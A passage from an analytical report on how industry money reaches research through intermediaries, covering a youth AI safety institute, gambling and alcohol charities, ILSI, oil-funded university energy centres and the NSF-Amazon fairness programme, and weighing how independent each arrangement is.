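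Competition law is another difficulty. Developers compete with one another and are the main customers for assessments of frontier models. If they agreed on which assessors to hire and how much to pay, they could hold down fees or shut an unwelcome assessor out of the market. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would help to address antitrust concerns, because someone other than the competitors would make these decisions. This separation might therefore protect the companies from a lawsuit as well as protecting the assessors, which gives the companies a self-interested reason to accept it. It is unclear how much separation a competition authority would require.

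The larger problem is getting companies to join. A developer that now chooses its own assessor would have to give up that choice and pay tens of millions of dollars to take part. Bero's experience suggests that some would decline, and those with the weakest safeguards would have the most to gain by staying out.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films, games and apps for parents, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026. The institute sets safety standards for AI products that children use, tests the products and publishes the results. Duffy's *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools* reported a starting budget of $20 million a year, more than the AI Safety Fund has had in total.

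Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as industry-related funders of the Youth AI Safety Institute. The other backers at launch were the Walton Family Foundation and several financiers, and the institute's list of funders now also includes the Bezos and Hewlett foundations. The institute acknowledges that some of its funders make AI products that it tests. Its list gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the budget an offended company could withdraw.

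The institute operates under Common Sense Media and has no separate owner or trustees. Vivek Murthy, the former US surgeon general, chairs its board of advisers. A conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of funders or partner organisations from that board. The institute is solely responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and has "complete editorial independence" over what it publishes. In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, Hendrix (2026) pressed Bruce Reed, the non-profit's head of AI, on the conflict of interest. Reed replied that the companies have no say in the tests or in what gets published, and that Common Sense Media has spent 20 years earning its independence by annoying the companies it rates.

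These safeguards cover the agenda, conduct and publication, but not renewal. The institute doesn't use blinding either. The launch announcement quoted executives from Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, so the funders got the kind of public credit that Bero's donors would have lost. That may help explain why they agreed to pay for tests of their own products.

The institute has already published a finding that reflects badly on a product of OpenAI. One of the institute's funders, the OpenAI Foundation, is separate from the company but has a large stake in it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. In October, the institute found that most of the product's safeguards failed, according to KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards*. Its executive director, Tom Siegel, recommended that teenagers not use it. The case is good evidence that the promise of editorial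 independence is real, and the evidence will be stronger if the foundation continues its funding.

Other ratings are harder to interpret. By the time of the launch, Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". The worst grade, "unacceptable risk", went to xAI's Grok, and the Youth AI Safety Institute has since given it to the AI features in Google Search. Neither xAI nor Google is a listed funder. The ratings could reflect favouritism towards funders or real differences between the products, but there are too few of them to tell.

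The ties to industry are political as well as financial. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged two competing California ballot initiatives into a single children's safety measure that both backed. Reed says the institute will not engage in advocacy, but its parent body will continue to. Common Sense Media therefore has a political ally among the companies it grades, and a rule about who sits on an advisory board can do little about that.

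Common Sense Media has also created a fund for outside research at Harvard, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing AI and Youth Safety Research Initiative* (2026). Any developer money that reaches those researchers will have passed through two organisations.

### Who pays for the crash tests

The institute models itself on car crash tests. Duffy credits independent crash testing since the mid-1990s with pushing car makers into changes that save thousands of lives a year. She points out that an AI product is harder to rate than a car because it has many uses and may change every week.

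The Youth AI Safety Institute modelled its public ratings on those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which runs independent crash tests in the United States, but the two are funded differently. Car insurers fund the crash tests. They pay out for injuries and wrecked cars, so they save money when cars are safer and gain nothing from a dangerous car getting a good rating. A tester that wants its funding renewed therefore has reason to be strict. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes part of its money from AI companies, which, like car makers, benefit from good ratings whether or not their products deserve them.

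Insurers care most about harms that lead to claims, so research they fund may neglect harms for which nobody can claim. This is still agenda bias, but it doesn't give insurers a reason to bury a bad result.

After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association was the start of TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. An association that insures the boilers it inspects has good reason to look for faults, because it may have to pay for the ones it misses.

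Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will play a similar part in AI by charging developers less if they undergo credible assessments. They admit this will be difficult, because car accidents are local and frequent enough for insurers to estimate their cost, while a serious AI failure could affect many countries at once. Insurers also need a reason to expect claims, so Koivula and Tlaie call for laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm from advanced AI. Several families have sued AI companies, alleging that chatbots encouraged their children's suicides. If such cases succeed, developers will want insurance against them, and insurers will want to know which chatbots are dangerous.

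## Charities funded by gambling, alcohol and food companies

A charity's trustees have a legal duty to serve its purposes, whatever its donors want. That should make an industry-funded charity harder for companies to steer than a fund run by their own association. The protection this duty gives depends on who appoints the trustees, who sets the charity's agenda and what the donors do when they dislike its decisions. British gambling companies' funding of charities over more than 20 years provides evidence on all three.

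### Gambling trustees break with their donors

GambleAware began in 2002 as the Gambling Industry Charitable Trust, after a government review called for a body to fund research and treatment for gambling harms, according to its final report, written with the consultancy New Philanthropy Capital (GambleAware, 2026). Gambling companies chose how much to give and when. The Gambling Act 2005 allowed the government to impose a levy instead, but no government did so for 20 years.

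In 2009, after a review by the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, the charity split in two. The industry-led GREaT Foundation raised the money, and the new Responsible Gambling Fund decided who received it. Separating these roles should have kept donors from choosing projects.

The fund cancelled the arrangement in August 2011, after two years, according to Civil Society's *'Unworkable' funding partnership between gambling charities shut down* (2011). The fund's spokesman said that gambling companies had been putting pressure on the foundation over how to spend the money, and that continuing would have broken charity law. He thought the main problem was the agenda, because the companies were much keener to fund treatment than research. The foundation's chairman, Neil Goulden, agreed that the arrangement was unworkable but blamed its cost. He wanted as much as possible of the £5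 million a year to reach people who needed help.

The fund's trustees had followed their legal duty, and their charity lost its income as a result, while the donors kept their money and their fundraising body. In 2012 the two charities merged into the Responsible Gambling Trust, which both raised and awarded the money. InterGame, a trade magazine, listed Goulden among the trust's trustees, along with the chief executive of the bookmaker Ladbrokes and the head of a trade association for online gambling. The planned board had five industry trustees, five independent trustees and a chair.

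Industry trustees then gradually left the board. An independent chair took over in 2016, when the charity became GambleAware, and in June 2018 the trustees agreed to stop appointing people employed in gambling. According to GambleAware's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025), the board chose new trustees itself, after interviews, for at most two three-year terms.

### How GambleAware spent the money

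Gambling companies' licences required them to contribute to research, education and treatment, but set no amount. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2019), GambleAware's chair, Kate Lampard, said that some companies gave nothing significant and that the charity spent a lot of its time writing to companies for money. Its income became more predictable in 2020, when the largest companies promised £100 million over four years.

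As a commissioner, GambleAware decided what services and studies were needed, chose organisations to provide them and monitored their work. It did not accept unsolicited applications. Its board and staff set the agenda, guided by a national strategy from the Gambling Commission. The charity paid for a telephone helpline, a network of treatment providers, school programmes, publicity campaigns and a research centre at the University of Bristol.

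In the year to March 2025 the charity spent £3.8 million on research, about 8 percent of the total, compared with £37.7 million on treatment and £7.4 million on education and prevention. According to the Responsible Gambling Fund's spokesman, gambling companies preferred this balance. They may not have caused it, since treatment is expensive and GambleAware had its own reason for keeping research small. Lampard told the Lords that the charity wanted to fund only studies that supported its treatment and prevention work, and that an independent institute should commission the rest.

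By its last years, the charity had rules on which donations to accept and how staff should deal with donors. It published a list of all donations every quarter, made its board minutes public, and invited the government and the Gambling Commission to observe board meetings. Nobody on its research committee had industry connections. From 2022, a council of people with experience of gambling harm advised the board.

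### The argument over its independence

In March 2024 the campaigner Will Prochaska and Annie Ashton, whose husband took his own life because of gambling harm, complained about GambleAware to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They argued that GambleAware had relied on industry money for so long that it based all its activities on the industry's framing of the problem (Good Law Project, *Charity Commission opens investigation into GambleAware*, 2024). Their case did not depend on showing that a company had altered a study.

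Civil Society's *Charity regulator assured of GambleAware's independence and closes case* (2024) reported that the Commission had opened a case but closed it in July. GambleAware quoted a letter in which the Commission said it was satisfied that reliance on industry money did not affect the charity's decisions. This is good evidence that donors weren't giving the trustees orders, but it doesn't settle the complaint about framing, because trustees can decide freely and still see the problem in a way that suits the donors.

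GambleAware's record on framing is better than its critics claimed. It described gambling harm as a public health problem rather than a personal failing. It had called for a compulsory levy since 2017, and its research on children led it to recommend stricter advertising rules. In May 2024 it proposed health warnings to replace the slogan "Take Time to Think". A trade association would not have funded any of this. According to SBC News (2026), Steve Hoare, editor of the *Player Protection Hub*, thought GambleAware had gone too far and adopted the "prohibitionist rhetoric" of anti-gambling campaigners.

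The safeguards failed to convince many of the people whose trust GambleAware needed. Lampard admitted that researchers were sometimes reluctant to take its money, and she didn't think the charity would ever solve this without a compulsory levy, although more researchers were applying than before. In 2022 NHS England stopped jointly funding specialist gambling clinics with GambleAware. *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* argues that no organisation that depends on the industry for its existence should hold research money, and suggests that the Medical Research Council hold it instead.

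This reluctance can distort research even if donors never interfere. If the researchers who most distrust the industry don't apply, the trustees can only choose from the rest.

### Closure and what went with it

In April 2025 the government introduced the levy, and GambleAware stopped taking industry donations. NHS England (treatment), the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (prevention) and UK Research and Innovation (research) were to take over its work. In July the charity announced that it would close (GambleAware, 2025), and it closed on 31 March 2026. Its leaders had told the Lords in 2019 that they would accept closure if the health service took over. But according to SBC News, the charity had hoped to remain the commissioner under the levy, so its campaign was less self-sacrificing than its final report suggests.

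Donations had fallen from £84.5 million to £27.4 million in the last year before the levy. In its accounts, the charity attributed the fall to smaller contributions from the four leading operators and a drop in regulatory settlements, which companies pay to resolve cases with the Gambling Commission. The four-year pledge was also ending, and the companies knew that compulsory payments were coming. The charity had campaigned for those payments, but its accounts do not mention retaliation as a motive for the fall in donations.

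GambleAware left behind national services. More than 110,000 people received support through its treatment network and helpline in the two years from April 2023, according to its final report. Of those who completed treatment, 93 percent reported an improvement. The figure excludes people who dropped out, and without a comparison group it can't show how many would have recovered anyway. But half the people in treatment had their first appointment within six days, and no other large source of money was available for this work.

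Many people in the field feared that dividing the work among three bodies would break up a system that had taken two decades to build. Jordan Lea, founder of the support organisation Deal Me Out, warned of a "sector-wide brain drain". SBC News (2025) reported that GambleAware's chief executive, Zoë Osmond, had asked the government what would happen to the charity's digital tools, including a self-assessment quiz that over 160,000 people had used.

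On the day GambleAware closed, the software company Gamban ended TalkBankStop, a free scheme that combined tools for blocking gambling sites with confidential support. Gamban blamed the new prevention commissioner's decision not to fund it because it was a limited company. The government also had to offer three-month grants to keep charities going during the handover. Replacing an established intermediary therefore disrupted services, though this is stronger evidence about how the government managed the change than about whether gambling companies should fund a charity.

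### Drinkaware and the wording on cancer

Drinkaware is a charity, funded by the alcohol industry, that educates the British public about alcohol. McCambridge, Kypri and colleagues (2013), in *Be aware of Drinkaware*, trace it to a 2006 agreement between government agencies and the Portman Group, an alcohol industry body. They argue that the Portman Group designed the charity to serve the industry, and point out that addiction researchers who kept their distance from the Portman Group had not kept their distance from Drinkaware. If they are right, separate charitable status gave the industry credibility it could not get through its own trade body.

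The most serious criticism of Drinkaware concerns cancer. Researchers writing in *Drug and Alcohol Review* analysed what 27 organisations with industry links, including Drinkaware, told the public about alcohol and cancer. *Reply to Comment on Maani Hessari*, by some of the same researchers, summarises the three tactics they found: denying or leaving out the evidence, mentioning cancer but misrepresenting the risk, and drawing attention away from alcohol's own effect on common cancers. These findings describe the whole group, so they don't show how far Drinkaware used each tactic.

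Drinkaware disputed the analysis. John Larsen, who worked for the charity, and several of its medical advisers replied in *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website* (Larsen, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) that the study had ignored much of the website's content, as well as the order and prominence of what it said about cancer. The objection is fair in principle, because a whole page may give a reader a different impression than extracts do.

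But a government partner had similar concerns. *The Perils of Partnership* examines emails between Drinkaware and Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, about a joint campaign called Drink Free Days. The agency's head questioned in the week before the launch whether Drinkaware should say that alcohol "contributes" to cancer or "causes" it. He believed the evidence supported "causes", and asked for every effort to resolve this by the next day. The two organisations then agreed to commission a joint review of Drinkaware's website. The agency wanted the campaign to succeed, so its concern is harder to dismiss than the critics' study.

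Another dispute was about what Drinkaware chose to talk about. Maani Hessari, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2019), in *Alcohol Industry CSR Organisations*, compared the Twitter activity of Drinkaware and other organisations. They argued that industry-funded bodies emphasise personal responsibility and distract from policies that would reduce drinking across the population, and therefore profits. In *Comment on MaaniHessari*, Drinkaware's independent medical panel (Sim, Chick and colleagues, 2019) called this description of the charity highly misleading and said it was confident that Drinkaware did not exist to protect the alcohol market.

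A charity's medical advisers can correct what it writes about breast cancer, and they are well placed to know whether anyone has pressed them to change it. They have less influence over whether the charity campaigns for measures that would cut its donors' sales.

### The International Life Sciences Institute

Food companies have funded research through a much larger non-profit, the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI). Alex Malaspina, a Coca-Cola executive, founded it in the United States in 1978 and was its president until 2001. It grew to 18 bodies worldwide. Companies gave it an initial endowment of $22 million, but it still depended on its donors. Steele, Ruskin and Stuckler (2020), in *Pushing partnerships*, report that member companies supplied about two thirds of its income in 2015, $11.6 million of $17.7 million.

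Their evidence comes from emails and attachments that US Right to Know, a consumer group, obtained from American public universities under freedom-of-information laws. Two researchers separately read about 15,000 pages, looking for evidence for and against industry influence. Some of the clearest signs of influence concerned the agenda. For 2015, Coca-Cola earmarked $350,000 for a travel award for young scientists and a programme that managed ILSI's dealings with the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's food agency.

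The emails also show how companies could influence a paper without appearing on it. Bruce Chassy, a retired food scientist at the University of Illinois, advised a Monsanto scientist that only academics should sign a planned article, to make it more credible, though people from industry could still contribute. The Monsanto scientist, who had chaired ILSI's biotechnology committee, replied that future projects would start with a mixed group from industry, government and universities. Academics would then do the work and bring it back to the group for "a final reality check" rather than approval.

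A review of advice on sugar shows how an intermediary can hide the source of the money. The researchers found no reliable evidence for strong links between the recommended limits on sugar and ill health. They named ILSI as their funder but not the companies that funded ILSI. After the Associated Press questioned the paper, a correction added that an ILSI committee on carbohydrates had paid for the review and that ILSI had approved its scope. The researchers maintained that they had written the protocol and carried out the study independently.

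In 2015 ILSI suspended its Mexican branch after the branch sponsored a conference on sweeteners at which speakers discussed taxing soft drinks. In *Are industry-funded charities promoting "advocacy-led studies" or "evidence-based science"?* (2019), Steele, Ruskin and colleagues interpreted the suspension as punishment for straying from the industry's message. They quoted an email in which Malaspina called the affair "a real mess" and hoped that Coca-Cola and ILSI would recover. ILSI later produced minutes in which the stated reason was a breach of its ban on lobbying and advocacy. It reinstated the branch in September 2016. Both explanations may be true, since a ban on advocacy can also keep a branch away from subjects that its donors dislike.

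In its *ILSI Response to The New York Times*, ILSI (2019) called the paper's description of it incorrect and said that all its branches balance industry involvement. The studies have weaknesses. US Right to Know requested emails from people it chose for their known industry links, and one of its staff, Gary Ruskin, co-wrote both studies. Many of the most damaging emails came from Malaspina, who had stopped running ILSI more than a decade earlier. But the earmarked money appears in ILSI's own board minutes, and the sugar paper's authors publicly corrected their funding statement, so these findings don't depend on how Malaspina's emails are interpreted.

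The WHO proposed classing ILSI as a private-sector body, and the WHO's executive board ended official relations with ILSI in January 2015. ILSI has also helped to write principles of scientific integrity, a process that *Beyond nutrition and physical activity* studied through internal documents. Helping to write such rules gives an industry-funded body some say over how others judge research like its own.

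### When donors can leave

Trustees have the most power over money they already hold. They can award a grant to a critic or publish an unwelcome study, and the donors can't reverse the decision. But they don't control next year's donations. In October 2019 GambleAware had £13 million in cash but had promised £25 million in grants up to March 2022, so it needed more donations to pay them. By March 2025 it had £44.8 million in reserve, about eleven months' spending, which allowed it to keep services running while donations fell. The Responsible Gambling Fund was in a much weaker position in 2011, since it expected to have no reason to exist once its agreement ended.

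Donors can also put pressure on a charity by moving their money to another one, even if they give the same amount overall. Lampard worried that gambling companies would put their money into "pet projects". They had not consulted GambleAware about how to spend the £100 million when they first promised it, and she did not assume that her charity would receive all of it. Requiring companies to contribute therefore gives trustees little protection if the companies can choose who receives the money.

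Removing industry employees from a board helps, but doesn't by itself make the board independent. Alan Boobis, the chair of ILSI's board, was a professor. He also chaired a UN panel on pesticide residues when it assessed glyphosate, a weedkiller sold by Monsanto, one of ILSI's major donors. This doesn't show that he favoured Monsanto, but counting the company employees on ILSI's board would not have revealed the potential conflict of interest.

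Sometimes a donor leaves because a charity is too close to industry. Mars withdrew from ILSI at the end of 2018, objecting to "advocacy-led studies". Mars complained that the sugar paper made all industry-funded research look bad, although two of its own employees had been copied into emails about the project. A company that wants credible research may therefore stop funding a charity over bias, at least once the bias is public. Trustees can't count on this, because it depends on how much a donor values its reputation.

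The trustees of a charity funded by AI developers could ask for several years' money in advance and control it themselves, so that no company could cancel the next payment over a bad test result. This would protect a study published in the second year better than one published just before the donors decide whether to give again.

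## University energy research centres funded by oil companies

A university can usually survive the loss of a sponsor because it has students, public grants and other donors, so it should be able to bargain for better terms than a charity that may have to close if it loses its donors. When an oil company pays for a university research centre, a contract determines who sits on the centre's governing board, who picks the projects, how long the company can delay a publication, who owns the discoveries and how either side can end the arrangement.

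Much of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from *Big Oil Goes to College* (Washburn, 2010). The journalist Jennifer Washburn wrote it for the Center for American Progress, a liberal research and advocacy group. She collected ten contracts, mostly through public-records requests, and two lawyers assessed them against standards from a faculty committee at Cornell University. The contracts brought at least $833 million of company money to 13 universities and two federal laboratories.

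### The centres

The largest of the ten contracts created the Energy Biosciences Institute (EBI). In November 2007 BP agreed to spend $500 million over ten years at the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, mainly on turning plants into fuel. At least $35 million a year was for academic research. The other $15 million a year was for BP's own laboratories, which were in the same university buildings and could keep their work secret.

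Stanford's Global Climate and Energy Project began in December 2002. ExxonMobil, General Electric, Toyota and the oil-services company Schlumberger announced $225 million for basic research on energy technologies that emit less greenhouse gas. However, Stanford University's *Agreement for Global Climate and Energy Project* (2002) capped the four companies' combined payments at $20 million for the first term, which ran to August 2005. ExxonMobil had announced $100 million, but its share of the cap was under $9 million. Any further money depended on later extensions, so Stanford could not count on the full $225 million.

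BP has also funded Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative since 2000. The MIT Energy Initiative, founded in 2006, has had ExxonMobil, Shell and the Italian oil company Eni among its members. Washburn's ten contracts do not cover either initiative.

### Who governs and who chooses

BP set EBI's agenda before it chose a university. In 2006 it invited research groups to compete for funding with proposals on biofuels and a few related subjects. Berkeley's winning proposal gave the academic side three of the five votes on the governing board. When the two sides signed the contract, BP had four of the eight votes, as Burress (2007) reported in *BP research partnership contract is finally signed*.

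Graham Fleming, Berkeley's vice-chancellor for research, defended the equal split as a way to encourage "collaborative decision-making" and said BP had gained no veto over research. The contract doesn't support him on the veto, because a project failed if the board could not agree on it.

BP's veto gave it less power than a free choice of projects would have, because an executive committee made up mainly of academics screened proposals before EBI's board saw them. BP could block a project, but could not easily fund one that the academics had turned down. However, the contract did not guarantee the academic majority, and in 2010, ten of the eleven on the committee led projects that BP was paying for. According to Fleming, members left the room when the committee discussed their own proposals. This would have kept them from voting on their own grants, but all ten still had a reason to keep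 BP happy with the institute as a whole.

Many Berkeley academics accepted the deal. In spring 2007, the university's academic senate voted down a motion, backed by 17 professors, to give academics more say in running the institute, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics lose battle against BP* (2007).

At Stanford, only the sponsoring companies could vote on the management committee, which approved the budget and the research plan. Each company had one vote, and the project's director, a Stanford professor, sat on the committee without a vote. Stanford proposed the projects, and the contract sensibly barred employees of Stanford and of the sponsors from reviewing them. But independent experts reviewed the proposals only if the committee asked for it.

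The Stanford contract also limited the project to energy technologies, and none of its money could go to research on climate change itself or its effects. Some students and faculty found this troubling because they believed ExxonMobil had long tried to cast doubt on climate science. Sally Benson, then the project's director, replied that cutting emissions required major technical advances and that basic research suited doctoral students. Both of her points are reasonable, but even the fairest review of proposals could not have corrected this gap, because proposals on the damage from warming were ineligible.

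By Washburn's count, only one of the ten contracts left the university with majority control of the governing body, and four gave the sponsors full control. Eight let the sponsors control project selection. None required independent experts to review proposals, though such review did not apply to Arizona State University's contract, which had already identified the projects.

### Publication and ownership

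Universities secured better terms on publication. Nine of the ten contracts affirmed their right to publish, so these sponsors had no general veto of the kind that held up Betty Dong's thyroid study. They could only delay a paper, to remove confidential information or apply for a patent. BP had 30 days to review a paper from EBI and could hold it for another 60 if it wanted a patent.

All ten contracts allowed publication delays longer than the 60-day maximum that NIH generally recommends. Sponsors of a Colorado biofuels centre could delay a paper for 210 days, and one Chevron contract let the company delay even a student's thesis for up to a year. The Stanford contract kept results confidential for 60 days and then allowed whatever further time was "reasonable" for filing a patent application. Benson said this meant a maximum of 60 days, but the contract set no such limit.

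An AI developer would have a stronger reason to ask for a delay, because publishing a way around a model's safeguards before the developer has blocked it could help attackers. A fixed deadline would give the company time to make repairs without letting it hold a paper back indefinitely.

Stanford researchers could publish in journals, but both the university and the sponsors needed the management committee's approval for press releases about the project. The companies therefore controlled how Stanford announced findings to people outside the field.

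The companies also benefited from the university's name. A newspaper advertisement for the project carried Stanford's seal and the signature of Lynn Orr, the project's director at the time. According to Washburn, the advertisement angered many faculty and students because they thought it implied that the evidence on climate change was still inconclusive.

Stanford owned the project's patents, and every sponsor could use them free of charge. At first, nobody else could get a licence until five years after a patent was issued, unless all the sponsors agreed to a shorter wait. A new contract removed this restriction in 2008. At EBI, BP could take an exclusive licence to an academic invention, usually for no more than $100,000 a year in royalties. Sean O'Connor, one of the lawyers who assessed the contracts for Washburn, thought the cap might do little harm because few University of California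 inventions earn more than that. The academic partners kept the right to use the inventions in their own research and share them with other non-profits.

An exclusive licence makes commercial sense for a new fuel, since a company may not build a plant if rivals can copy the process. It makes less sense for AI safety research, because if one developer had the only licence to a method for detecting deceptive models, the method would not protect people using its competitors' products.

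### Contracts and what people do with them

Washburn invited the ten lead universities to comment, and seven did. Several administrators objected that she had judged the universities by their contracts alone and ignored university rules and everyday practice. They also thought she gave too little weight to the public benefit of bringing private money and expertise into clean-energy research. Fleming called her approach a "fundamental methodological flaw" and pointed out that Berkeley's rules on conflicts of interest applied to every research contract. Benson said independent experts reviewed all the Stanford project's proposals, although the contract didn't require it.

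Washburn answered that a voluntary practice can end at any time. The EBI contract also stated that it was the entire agreement between the parties, so in her lawyers' view Berkeley could not rely on unwritten customs to bind BP. Nobody had tested the contracts in court, and a judge might reject some of the lawyers' readings.

The universities are right that a contract shows only what a sponsor may do, so Washburn's findings about what the contracts permit are not evidence that oil companies distorted the research. But sponsors can also have more influence in practice than the contract gives them. The director of the Colorado biofuels centre told Washburn that its sponsors had a more central role in choosing projects than the written agreement provided for. Informal arrangements are therefore a weak reason to trust a centre whose contract gives the sponsor too much power.

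### When BP cut back

The EBI contract protected researchers from a sudden loss of funding only for the first three years, when BP could not leave unless its partners broke the agreement. The academic partners could also end the contract, which most of the other universities could not do.

In December 2014, BP used an option to reduce its payments. It withdrew $75 million of the $500 million, according to Investigate Midwest (2015). Research on making fuel from the woody parts of plants, more than half of the institute's work, was to stop. IPBiz's *BP pulls plug on funding UC/Berkeley biofuel work* (2015) quotes a report that the company was cutting nearly a third of its funding for 2015 and that about 150 researchers, students and support staff would lose their jobs. The institute had to look for money from other energy companies.

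BP blamed its decision on a difficult business environment, and there is no sign that it was punishing anyone for a bad result. Christopher Rao, a researcher at the University of Illinois, attributed the decision to falling oil and gas prices and to BP's weak finances after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. His team had been about to demonstrate two technologies on a larger scale, which he thought would have shown BP that its investment was paying off.

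Researchers can lose industry funding when the sponsor's commercial plans change, and they can't reduce that risk by pleasing the sponsor. BP dropped a project at Arizona State University in 2009 after deciding that fuel from bacteria did not suit its business. The US Department of Energy then gave the researchers $5.2 million to continue. Without public funding, the work might have ended.

Stanford University's contract handled renewal better. Each summer the parties considered adding another year. If they didn't add one, the project would normally run for another 24 months before closing. If the sponsors had refused an extension because they disliked a result, the researchers would have had two years to publish and find other money.

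Other clauses weakened this protection. The sponsors could end the project early without giving a reason, as long as they covered the cost of winding it down. Stanford also needed every sponsor's consent to accept outside funding for the project, so any one company could stop the project from becoming less dependent on its sponsors. An AI safety centre could copy the two-year notice period and leave out both clauses.

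### Reports on natural gas

Most of the contracts Washburn studied paid for technology, where a sponsor has little to gain from a false result because a fuel that doesn't work won't sell. Energy policy centres write reports that advise governments on which fuels to support, so a favourable report can be valuable to a sponsor even if its argument is weak. Natural gas is a good test case because it emits less carbon dioxide than coal when burned, but it competes with renewable energy and oil companies sell a lot of it.

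Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, used software to score the sentiment of more than a million sentences from centres' reports. The sample covered 26 centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to the Russell Sage Foundation. Centres that relied heavily on fossil-fuel companies for funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Papp told Gizmodo that centres less dependent on this funding favoured renewables.

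This pattern does not prove that the money changed what anyone wrote. Oil companies may choose centres that already favour gas, and researchers who see a future for gas may choose to work there. The centres may also study different questions. A report on replacing coal in power stations will probably be more favourable to gas than one on reaching zero emissions, even if the same person writes both. Oostrom could compare trials of the same drugs under different funders, but policy reports can rarely be matched this way. A stronger test would follow individual centres before and after they gained or lost oil money.

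Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, also dispute the measurement. They object that the software, a simple rules-based tool called VADER, can mistake a positive sentence for praise of gas. For example, it would probably give a high score to a sentence calling solar power a wonderful alternative to natural gas. They asked ChatGPT to judge 1,556 sentences that mentioned natural gas, taken from reports by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, which the study had classed as fossil-funded, and got drastically different results. Bordoff is the centre's founding director, so he has a stake in the argument, but anyone can check the objection by reading the sentences.

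Bordoff and Heal argue persuasively that the tool misread individual sentences. But if it misread every centre's sentences in the same way, the errors would mostly make the difference between centres look smaller. They would create a false difference only if fossil-funded centres wrote in a different style, perhaps with more about "strong" demand and "growing" markets. The ChatGPT test can't show whether they did, because its 1,556 sentences all came from one centre. The link between funding and tone is plausible, especially given the evidence from medicine, but repeating the whole comparison with a better tool would be more valuable than the original result.

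### Influence outside the contract

Even a well-written research contract does not affect a company's other ties to a university. DeSmog's *How Oil And Gas Companies Infiltrate Higher Education to Maintain Influence* (2024) describes a former Exxon executive on a university's board of trustees, industry representatives who developed undergraduate courses, and universities that leased out their land for fracking. A company with such ties may influence university leaders even if it has no say in a particular research centre.

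*Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024) is the first literature review of the subject. It covers work on universities in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and concludes that the fossil-fuel industry uses universities to obstruct action on climate change. It draws on investigations by academics and civil society groups, who probably looked hardest where they already suspected a problem, so it is better evidence of the forms that influence takes than of how common it is.

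One of the reviewers, Geoffrey Supran, described a subtler effect in Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*. He once had only positive associations with the oil companies, and began to question them when he paid more attention to their political activities. He compared this to the effect of gifts that Sah describes, but added that a conflict of interest does not necessarily mean that someone is biased. MIT did not respond when the outlet asked how the university limits this kind of bias.

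Hiltner and colleagues also found that universities' secrecy about these partnerships makes them hard to study. Texas A&M University refused to give Washburn its contract with Chevron until the state's attorney general ruled that it had to. Even then, an official would not tell her how much Chevron had invested so far. Public-records laws generally don't apply to private universities, and Stanford published its contract only after pressure on campus. Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, which do a great deal of AI research, are private. If an AI developer funds a safety centre at one of them, outsiders may never see the terms unless the contract requires the university to publish them.

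## Government science agencies as intermediaries

A government science agency gets nearly all its money from taxpayers, so a company cannot force it to close by withdrawing funding. It also publishes its calls for research proposals, including the terms on which a company contributes, and journalists can often obtain its emails under freedom-of-information laws. In these respects an agency should be a stronger intermediary than a charity or a private university.

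### How the money passes through

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research in most fields of science and engineering, largely at universities. When a company wants to contribute, it first agrees with the agency on a subject and on how much each will pay. The agency then publishes a call for proposals. A programme officer chooses outside experts, usually three to ten, to review each proposal and tries to make sure that they have no conflicts of interest. The officer uses their reviews to recommend which projects to fund, and a more senior official decides. The agency handles about 55,000 proposals a year in this way and funds about 11,000, so it doesn't need a new selection process for each donor.

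This keeps the company out of selection. But the company can still influence the subject of the call before researchers apply, and decide afterwards whether to fund another round. During the research, it may also offer software, computing time or help from its staff, which researchers can come to depend on.

### Fairness in AI with Amazon

In 2019 NSF and Amazon committed up to $10 million each over three years to research on fairness in AI, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. Much of this research looks for ways to stop AI systems from treating some groups worse than others, for example when they screen job applicants. Amazon had a stake in the subject because it was then defending its facial-recognition software against findings that the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women.

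In its first call, NSF (2019) stated that Amazon would not take part in the proposal review, observe it or receive any proposals. The agency would tell the company only how many proposals it received, how many organisations applied and how the reviewers' ratings were distributed. NSF planned to make six to nine awards of $750,000 to $1.25 million each, from a first-year budget of $7.6 million.

Once NSF had chosen the winners, the separation between Amazon and the researchers became much weaker. NSF gave Amazon the winners' names and budgets, and Amazon paid its share through a separate agreement with each winner, which it managed at its own discretion. It could require phone calls, site visits and progress reports in its own format. Each team also had to send someone to two meetings a year, one in Washington and one in Seattle, Amazon's home city. The researchers therefore knew which company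 to please if they wanted more money, as did the physicians who had to write thank-you notes.

NSF limited what Amazon could do during a project. The company's researchers could advise a team only if the team agreed, and teams did not have to follow the advice or use Amazon's software or computers. Teams were told to share with Amazon only what they intended to share widely. They had to publish all their results promptly, apart from a possible delay to file for a patent, and the call gave Amazon no right to review papers first. These terms are better than those in the oil companies' university contracts.

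Amazon received a free licence to any invention from the research. It could also use the software in its own closed products, because the call required licences that allow this and ruled out those that oblige users to share their improvements. Other companies could use the software on the same terms, which avoids the problem with BP's exclusive licences.

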